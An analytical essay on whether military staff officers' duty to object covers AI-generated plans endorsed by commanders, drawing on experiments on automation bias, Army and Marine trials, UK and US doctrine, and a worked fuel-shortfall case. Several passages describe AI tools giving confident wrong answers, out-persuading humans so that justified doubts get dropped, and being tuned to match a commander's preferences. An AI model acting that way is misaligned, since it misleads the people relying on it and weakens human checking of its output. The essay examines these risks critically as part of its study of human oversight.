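The college has also tried language models in wargaming, and *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) presents this as an example for the rest of the Army. According to another Small Wars Journal account, of a wargame at the college in November 2025, AI raised output and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. Novices have the most to gain from such help but are also the least likely to notice subtle mistakes in it.

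At the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, a small number of students had a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) examined how they used it, drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and were more eager to use it outside their own specialty. One Army artillery officer, for example, was much more eager to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the tool often found that its answers repeated what they already knew. Students also tended to ask one another before consulting the tool.

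Chapa and Cantu see this mainly as an obstacle to adoption. It is also partly reassuring about deference, since experts didn't defer to the tool in their own field. But the officers who relied on it most were those least able to check it. An artillery officer standing in as a logistics planner may not notice that a fuel estimate is wrong. A full brigade staff has a logistician to catch the error, but a staff reduced because it uses AI may not have one.

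Even a full staff can lose some of its independence if everyone consults the same model. Defense One (2026) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper that found language models can make users think more alike and marginalise "alternative voices and reasoning strategies". If three officers doubt the bridge plan but drop their doubts after consulting the same tool, the colonel will hear three officers agree and may not realise that they all relied on that tool.

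### What controlled experiments found

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at features such as wing and tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

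In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate the risk from a bad recommendation because the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

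They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These two figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to count rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice if none were left out, and the analysis includes 516. The finding on automation bias doesn't have this problem.

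Cadets also differ greatly from a brigade staff. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for very little course credit, and each worked alone on a puzzle with a definite answer. Unlike the cadets, a planner who doubts a river crossing has no picture guide to check it against.

The largest military experiments come from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system used to recommend targets. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky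 explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the gap and that there was no evidence of automation bias. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Participants who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes aren't necessarily showing better judgment, because they may be rejecting sound recommendations along with bad ones. The explanations also narrowed the gap by making the AI's recommendations more acceptable, and a convincing explanation might make a bad target more acceptable too.

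Reports from the war in Gaza have suggested far more deference. In an essay for the Army War College's War Room, Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like little more than "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds were likely wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. If so, the operators' superiors made the important decision about how far to trust the system.

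Civilian research on this question is mixed. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an experiment in which 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, so their lower reliance may reflect confidence in their own forecasts more than distrust of algorithms.

In *Turning off your better judgment*, 1,445 online workers sorted images in tasks they could do perfectly without help. Many still followed wrong AI recommendations, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. They conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-life effects. That may help explain why the Israeli participants were so wary of strikes that would do great damage. It also suggests that staffs could be more deferential in exercises, where nobody gets hurt and they learn to work with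 the tools.

### Better models and harder errors

Questioning a machine can also do harm when the machine is right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

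AI tools can also outperform human planners. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force found they did so in an experiment with software from six companies. The human planners had an unfamiliar scenario and unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, but the scenario was also new to the AI tools. A staff that rejected every AI plan on principle would sometimes reject the better plan.

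However, mistakes are harder to catch when a tool is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An engineer who has checked fifty AI bridge assessments and found them all correct will probably look less carefully at the next one. Models have improved since 2025 and produce fewer bad plans, but that improvement is also a reason to worry more about deference.

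The tone of an answer gives the engineer little help in judging whether it is right. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. In September 2026 the figure was 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November the firm put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent. Because the measure leaves out correct answers, a model that answered 90 questions in 100 correctly and guessed wrong on 59 percent of the rest would give only about six wrong answers. It might present those six as smoothly as the correct ones.

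Current models are also very persuasive. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in June 2026 that leading models out-persuaded expert humans in conversation and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. An engineer has more ways to check a claim about a bridge than a donor has to check an appeal. Still, an engineer who types a justified doubt into the planning tool may get a persuasive rebuttal and drop the point without telling the colonel.

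Hill and Gerras argue that time pressure makes all of this worse. Officers facing too many AI recommendations might approve them in bundles, accept them without proper scrutiny or quietly change the system's settings. This is a prediction, but Gerras also co-wrote the study of false reports in the Army, and officers could easily make another false report by ticking a box marked "human validated" for a recommendation they hadn't properly checked.

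### Safeguards

The trials and the War College commentary led to a range of proposals, mostly based on experience.

| Source | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Think about the problem before asking the tool; make models fail in training so planners see their limits; have a person brief the plan and own the result; stop using the tool when the staff no longer understands the plan |
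| Denzel | Give the commander several AI framings, with an analysis of where each one fails and which trade-offs need a decision |
| Modern War Institute | Write limits into standing procedures before an operation; require explicit human validation of the commander's intent and the choice of main operation; name who checks each kind of product; practise planning without the tools |
| Small Wars Journal | Keep people checking the output; train staffs to write complete instructions for AI; keep source documents up to date |
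| Chapa and Cantu | Train and coach users; prepare standard prompts; set points at which the team must bring in AI output |
| Wilcox and Pfaff | Test tools in war games at military colleges; require them to show uncertainty and the sources of their data |

Denzel's proposal is the most helpful to an officer with doubts. If every AI plan must come with an explanation of where it could fail, criticising the plan becomes part of the engineer's job, and the engineer no longer has to interrupt a briefing to do it.

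Chapa and Cantu's checkpoints could help or hurt, depending on whether people form their own view before seeing the AI's. If the engineer writes down a view of the crossing and then compares it with the AI's, everyone can see any disagreement. An engineer who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, as the team in the July game did. Wilcox and Metcalf are right that people should think first, but their own example shows how tempting it is to ask the AI as soon as the rules allow.

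Naming a checker for each product also makes sense, provided the checker has the knowledge and time to do it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but the adviser's representative hadn't read the reports.

### When a superior backs the algorithm

None of these trials tested how a staff treats an AI recommendation after its commander has openly favoured it. The closest experiments varied who could see a worker using AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an image task relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they used them, a drop equivalent to overruling 14 percent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. An online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that participants who worried about how others saw them used AI significantly less and did worse, although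 they were rewarded only for accuracy.

These workers probably thought that relying on AI would make them look less capable. If a colonel has just praised an AI-generated bridge plan, the engineer instead risks looking foolish or difficult by rejecting it, and so will probably follow the AI more closely. That is a reasonable guess from the experiments, but neither tested it.

In the West Point study, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made very little difference. A colonel who says that a tool has been right all year gives the staff a similar assurance. The colonel also writes their evaluation reports, which adds a pressure that was not part of the experiment.

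Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants could do harm even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. He found that their trust depended on features such as precision, human control and international oversight (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He takes this as evidence that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. But citing other research, he also suggests that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have watched others use it, and he expects leaders' example to have a powerful effect in the military.

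In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) argued that officers can support using such technologies without trusting them. If he is right, a staff may read more into a commander's approval than the commander meant. A colonel might back an AI plan because time is short or because division headquarters wants brigades to use the tool. A staff engineer who hears only the approval may assume that the colonel has checked a bridge in the plan.

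## Does the duty to object cover an AI recommendation the commander endorses?

Under both American and British rules, the duty to object covers an AI recommendation the commander endorses, at least until the commander decides. A planning tool can't give orders, so its output is advice, and a commander who endorses that advice hasn't yet told anyone to carry it out. The endorsement makes objecting riskier but doesn't change the duty. Officers have to work this out from rules written for human planners, because neither country seems to have published a rule for this situation.

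### Advice, endorsement and orders

In the U.S. Army, command authority belongs only to individuals, so software can't hold it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* points out that a court can convict and punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot.

Legally, a general who says "I like this one" about a plan has not given an order, whether the plan came from an AI or a captain. But once the general orders the plan, an officer can't treat it as less binding because a machine drafted it.

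Officers can't always tell whether a commander has decided. "Let's go with that" at the end of a briefing could be an order or a passing preference. An officer with a doubt can ask, "Is that your decision, or are we still comparing?" This is a polite way to let the commander know that the officer has more to say.

### A plan that needs too much fuel

Suppose an armoured division is planning a six-day advance to a river. Its planning tool ranks a wide sweep around the enemy's flank first among several courses of action. The sweep needs 500,000 litres of fuel a day, but the division's logistics officer has only enough trucks to deliver 350,000. If the division starts with 600,000 litres in reserve, it can cover the daily shortfall of 150,000 litres for four days, and tanks will start to run out of fuel on the fifth.

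The plan would work for a three-day sweep, which would use only 450,000 litres of the reserve. "We run short on day five" is therefore a much more useful objection than "we can't supply this".

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI in headquarters, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm in time. The fuel gap is a puzzle, so the logistics officer and the general can settle it by counting trucks. An officer who only has a feeling that the enemy will see the sweep coming has the same duty to speak, but will find it much harder to make the case.

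While the staff is still comparing plans, the logistics officer has a formal reason to object. American planning doctrine requires each course of action to be feasible, meaning that the unit has the time and resources to carry it out. The U.S. Army manual says only that staff "must feel free" to speak, whereas the Marine Corps and the British Army make speaking a duty, but all three would favor raising the fuel issue at this stage.

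Suppose the general calls the sweep the best plan of the year and adds that the tool has been right all week. The duty to speak continues under the Marine rule, because the general hasn't stated a decision, and under the British guide, because the general hasn't yet considered the challenge. The U.S. Army expects officers to carry out decisions with enthusiasm, but there is no decision to carry out yet.

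The logistics officer now has to contradict the general as well as the software, and the general ranks the officer against others competing for promotion. The British advice to raise a problem privately may help, but the officer should do it soon, because the rest of the staff will be turning the sweep into an order. The officer need only say, "The sweep needs 500,000 litres a day and I can deliver 350,000. With the reserve, we run short on day five." The officer might add that the general could borrow trucks from the corps, leave some vehicles behind or pause on day four. But British superiors aren't supposed to demand a solution, so an officer without one should still speak.

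After the order, the logistics officer's duty depends largely on what the general knew. If the general heard the figures and ordered the sweep anyway, the argument is over, and the officer's job is to make 350,000 litres go as far as possible. The general may expect the enemy to collapse by day three. Pfaff cites Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, which Grant won after leaving his supply lines behind, against the accepted principles of the time. Pfaff concedes that this may have been a gamble rather than a brilliant insight. Grant's army could also take food from the countryside, but a modern division is unlikely to obtain 150,000 litres of diesel a day that way.

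If the general never heard the figures, the logistics officer should report them even after the order, and doing so doesn't reopen a settled argument. British military law treats a command as lawful only if it is possible to carry out, and nobody can deliver 500,000 litres with trucks that can carry only 350,000. But the division can still begin the sweep on the first morning, so the shortage doesn't release anyone from the order to start. The logistics officer also may not falsely report that deliveries are on schedule, as army companies have reported training they never did.

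On day five, a tank battalion stops twenty kilometres short of the river with almost no fuel and no radio contact. The general's intent was to keep enemy reinforcements from crossing, and the battalion can reach a ridge where its guns would cover the main road from the crossing. Under the American rules on disciplined initiative, the battalion commander should take the ridge and report as soon as possible. Paragraph 47 of the British Followership Note would also support this. Both apply in the same way even though software drafted the original plan.

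Software could still make it unclear during the operation whether a message is advice or an order. A new recommendation from the tool to press on to the river is advice, but the same words are an order if headquarters sends them as an amendment to the existing one, even if nobody there read them closely. A battalion commander who gets a strange instruction and has a working radio should ask whether a person approved it.

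Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a related danger, that commanders will judge an operation by the output of the system that helped plan it. If the system assumes that fuel arrives as planned, its map may show the battalion at the river when the tanks are stuck in a field without fuel. The commander needs the battalion's own report to learn where it actually is.

### What differs from challenging a human planner

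If a captain had written the plan for the sweep, the logistics officer could ask why it left out the 350,000-litre limit. The captain might admit to using last month's truck numbers, and they could fix the plan in two minutes. A language model will also give a reason when asked, but the reason may not show how it produced the plan. Pfaff describes an image classifier that seemed very good at telling huskies from wolves until researchers found it was relying on snow in the background.

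The logistics officer should therefore spend less time asking the tool why it chose the sweep and more time checking what went into the plan, such as how many trucks it assumed and whether anyone had entered the current number. Pfaff also lists five questions from the philosopher Douglas Walton to ask before acting. They ask whether there are other ways to reach the goal, whether the chosen way is best, whether other goals matter, whether the goal is possible, and what side effects it would have. The officer can ask these without knowing how the tool produced the plan, and asking whether the goal is possible would expose the fuel gap.

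Time is another difference. A tool may produce a plan in a minute, but the logistics officer may need forty minutes to phone the truck companies. If the captain were writing the plan, the officer could make those calls in the meantime. With the tool, everyone waits for the officer, who looks like the cause of the delay. Annett and Giordano warn that the pace of AI-assisted operations leaves people less time to reflect, even when they formally keep the authority to decide.

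It can also be unclear who is responsible for the plan. One officer may have typed the request, another supplied the data, a company built the model and the general endorsed the result. Annett and Giordano expect authority to spread across designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous, which would make it harder to say who is responsible. An officer who raises the fuel gap may find that everyone agrees it is a problem but nobody thinks they are responsible for fixing it. Most of this problem would go away if one person had to brief and take responsibility for each AI plan, as Wilcox and Metcalf propose.

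The general's own requests may also shape the plan. If the general asked for a bold plan that reaches the river quickly, that request favored a sweep. The general may then feel that an independent adviser has confirmed a hunch, when the tool has mostly repeated it. One of Pfaff's proposed design standards, "cognitive resonance", could make this worse. It is a measure from the researchers Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz of how well a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. A tool that scored 1 would never recommend anything the general disliked. Pfaff also wants systems to show their uncertainty and encourage inquiry, and a good design would have to put those aims ahead of pleasing the user.

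### An AI commander that is always available

One American regiment has gone further and built an imitation of its commander. *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (Eads, 2025) describes D6.1, a ChatGPT persona of Colonel Donald Neal of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany. Eads, then the regiment's executive officer, had the chatbot interview him about Neal for about eight hours, and added Neal's written guidance and the result of a Myers-Briggs personality test. During a command post exercise, D6.1 wrote a mission statement, planning guidance and, in less than thirty seconds, the criteria for comparing courses of action.

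Eads reports that the staff cut its planning time nearly in half, but we can't tell how much of the reduction came from D6.1 because the regiment made several other changes at the same time. It gave up PowerPoint slides, had its sections work in parallel on shared software, and accepted rougher plans. Eads preferred a 70 percent plan in three hours to a 90 percent plan in six to twelve.

Eads also doesn't report how often D6.1's guidance matched what Neal would have said. He refined the persona on real staff work, which probably helped, but a fair test would give Neal and D6.1 the same mission separately and compare their answers. Without that test, the claim that the commander is always available is too strong. At three in the morning, the staff has a prediction of what Neal would say, based on his documents and his executive officer's opinion of him, and D6.1 doesn't have Neal's command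 authority.

Suppose the logistics officer asks such a persona whether the general would accept a pause on day four. It replies that the general values speed, and the officer drops the idea. The real general might have changed the plan immediately on hearing about the fuel, but the officer never mentions it. Nobody has rejected the objection, and there is no conversation with the general for anyone to review later.

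Letting the persona write the criteria carries a similar risk, because the criteria are meant to guard against bias. If an imitation of the general writes them, the winning plan will tend to suit the general's habits. The general will probably like that plan, but this approval is weak evidence that it is good.

Eads recognises the danger of relying too much on D6.1 and wants people to check its output. A persona could even help someone who disagrees. The logistics officer could rehearse the objection with it and find out which question the general is likely to ask before going to see the general.

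### Is it easier to fault a machine?

There is a good argument that AI will make disagreement easier. A captain whose plan is flawed may be embarrassed in front of the staff, and may remember who pointed out the flaw. Software has no career to damage, and an officer who says "the software used the wrong number of trucks" also lets the general drop the sweep without admitting a mistake. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* claims that people accept human mistakes more readily than machine mistakes, citing public anger at robot taxis. The article doesn't measure this among soldiers, but the cadets and Israeli personnel in recent experiments were also fairly wary of algorithms.

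This is probably right while the tool's output is one proposal among several, but it becomes less convincing as the general gets more involved. A general who has praised the plan in front of thirty people has something to lose if it fails a simple check. If the general wrote the request, or the tool imitates the general, criticising the output comes close to criticising the general. An officer may also worry about seeming to dislike new technology, especially if the general has promised superiors that the division will use it.

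Blaming the software is still a useful way to begin if the software is at fault. If the tool used old truck numbers, the logistics officer should say so. But if the general told the tool to ignore supply limits, blaming the software would be tactful but misleading. The general needs to know that the instruction caused the problem, or the next plan will have it too.

### How much an objection is worth

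Staff objections can be worth checking even if most of them are mistaken and, as a general might say, the staff always finds something wrong with a plan.

Suppose 10 percent of plans have a serious flaw, and an officer objects to 70 percent of the flawed plans and, by mistake, to 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, the officer objects to 7 of the 10 flawed ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Seven of those 16 objections are right, so a plan the officer objects to has about a 44 percent chance of being seriously flawed, compared with 10 percent for plans overall.

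The officer is wrong nine times in sixteen, so the general shouldn't drop a plan on this officer's objection alone. But checking the fuel figures might take half an hour, and a division that runs out of fuel could lose days. With these numbers, a reliable check is worth making whenever the loss from the delay is less than 44 percent of the loss the check would prevent if the officer is right.

The percentages are invented, and the result assumes that the officer's judgment is independent of the tool, based for example on a call to the truck companies. An officer who checks the fuel by asking the same tool may miss most of the flaws it missed, which would lower the 70 percent. The calculation also assumes that the general is as likely to endorse a flawed plan as a sound one. If the general is good at spotting flaws, fewer than 10 percent of the endorsed plans will have one.

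Independence matters even more when several people object. If a second officer with the same record judges the plan separately and also objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 44 percent to about 84 percent. It stays at 44 percent if the second officer is only repeating the first.

| Situation | Chance of a flaw if the officer objects | Chance of a flaw if the officer is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of plans are flawed | 44% | 4% |
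| The same, but endorsement makes the officer half as likely to object to any plan | 44% | 7% |
| A better tool, with 1% of plans flawed | 7% | 0.3% |

If a commander's endorsement halves the officer's objections to flawed and sound plans alike, each remaining objection is as strong a sign of a flaw as before. But the commander should be less reassured when the officer doesn't object, because the chance that the plan is flawed in that case roughly doubles.

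With a much better tool, an objection would be wrong about 93 percent of the time, and the general could reasonably ask for more than a vague doubt. The logistics officer has found a specific shortage of 150,000 litres a day. That is stronger evidence than a bad feeling, because anyone can have a bad feeling about a sound plan, but people much more rarely find such a specific shortage in one.

### What British and American policy covers

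The most relevant British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. In a 2025 report, the ministry called it the principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It covers tools that develop courses of action and plan logistics, so it would apply to the fuel case. The ministry uses "must" in it for compulsory rules and "should" for good practice.

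Paragraph 67 comes closest to protecting the logistics officer. It requires defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank "feel safe to discuss potential issues with an AI system". This seems to cover an officer who says that the tool ignores truck numbers. It less clearly covers an officer who says that the general shouldn't choose the sweep, because the paragraph appears in a passage about bias and harm and is more about faults in systems than faults in plans. The ministry also doesn't discuss what happens when a senior officer has already backed the output.

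Other parts of JSP 936 would help the logistics officer indirectly. Staff must label documents that they produced with AI, so the officer would at least know where the sweep came from. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that staff identify other sources of information when a tool gives "advice". The officer's own fuel estimate would be one such source. Humans remain responsible for how the forces use AI, and the ministry wants a named person to be accountable at each stage.

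The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a system reached a particular decision, and relies on tests of the system's overall performance. Such tests are a sensible way to decide whether to buy a tool, but they help the general much less in judging a single plan, because a tool that is right 95 percent of the time may still be wrong about that plan. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a newer version may be due or already in use.

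*Developing Command and Control* (JCCN 1/25), the Ministry of Defence's 2025 concept paper, calls in paragraph 1.3 for people who can "critically engage with emerging technology". This is helpful but does not address rank. In paragraph 3.7, the ministry hopes that AI will protect against faulty decisions and "drive conformity with strategy". Such conformity is useful when it stops a division from attacking the wrong town, but an officer could easily read the phrase as a reason not to question what the tool recommends.

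Elsewhere in the paper, the ministry imagines AI that listens to planning discussions, records the reasoning and points out inconsistencies in what people say. It also wants AI to find flaws in planning assumptions. Such tools could be very useful, and one might catch the fuel gap before the logistics officer does. But in these examples the AI checks the humans. Although the ministry insists that a person keep overall control and accountability, it doesn't describe how a junior officer would challenge the AI's output. This is a concept paper, not doctrine, so the ministry still has time to add that.

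The American position is harder to establish. Annett and Giordano read Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in all operational uses of AI. But the directive is about autonomy in weapon systems, not staff work such as a fuel plan, and is mainly concerned with human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon has launched GenAI.mil to bring AI into everyday work, and it is unclear whether any current policy protects a staff officer who questions a planning tool. The officer can still rely on the 2019 *Mission Command* manual's general promise that people may contradict their superiors, though the Army wrote it before staffs had language models to draft their plans.

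American officers who write about AI often encourage critical thinking, but mostly by commanders. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, expect the Army's advantage to come from commanders who understand their tools and "challenge their assumptions". This is good advice, but a general who already favors the sweep needs someone else to challenge those assumptions. Jensen and Kwon want leaders to practice constantly with simulated battles so that they learn to trust what AI agents produce. Such trust can be justified, but Jensen and Kwon don't discuss what a staff officer should do when a commander trusts a bad recommendation.

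### Changing doctrine, records and ratings

The simplest change would be to add a few sentences to the American planning manual and the British guide to challenge. They could read, "Output from an AI tool is staff advice. The duty to challenge it continues after a commander approves it and ends only when the commander makes a decision." This would give the logistics officer a rule to cite and the U.S. Army the clear stopping point that the Marine Corps already has. It would also have the same weakness as the Marine rule, because a general could still end the argument by deciding early.

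Doctrine could also ask commanders to withhold their opinion of an AI plan until the staff has spoken. This would reduce the problem, but staffs need to know what the commander wants, or they will waste hours on plans the commander would never choose. A reasonable compromise is for the commander to give the purpose and limits early but hold back any praise for a particular plan.

A second option is to keep a short record with each AI plan of who made the request, what data they used, who objected, and how the commander answered. For the fuel case, one line would be enough: "Needs 500,000 litres a day, can deliver 350,000, short on day five; commander requested corps trucks." The record would keep the objection from being forgotten between meetings. After a year, a headquarters could also use its records to estimate how often objections were right and replace the invented percentages.

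Recording objections has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Some officers will say less if they know someone is writing it down, and a general may resent a document that could later prove there was a warning. Other officers will object to everything to protect themselves. If an officer went from objecting to 10 percent of sound plans to objecting to 40 percent, a plan that drew an objection would have only a 16 percent chance of being flawed, and people would stop reading the log. It would be better to record only objections that name a specific fact or assumption, and to let officers raise early doubts off the record.

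Changing the ratings would address the officer's fear most directly, but it is the hardest change to make well. An army could forbid senior raters to mark someone down for objecting, but the rule would be almost impossible to enforce. Rewarding officers for the number of objections they raise would produce more bad ones. Rewarding accurate objections makes more sense, and would work for the fuel gap because the truck numbers can be checked. It would work badly for a warning about the enemy's intentions, since a general who heeds it may never find out whether it was right.

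An army could instead make the check a routine part of the job, as Denzel's proposal would do for criticism of AI plans. Before the general sees an AI plan, the logistics officer would have to write down how much fuel it needs and how much is available. This would take perhaps half an hour for every plan, even the sound ones, and a busy officer might eventually start copying the fuel figure from the tool.
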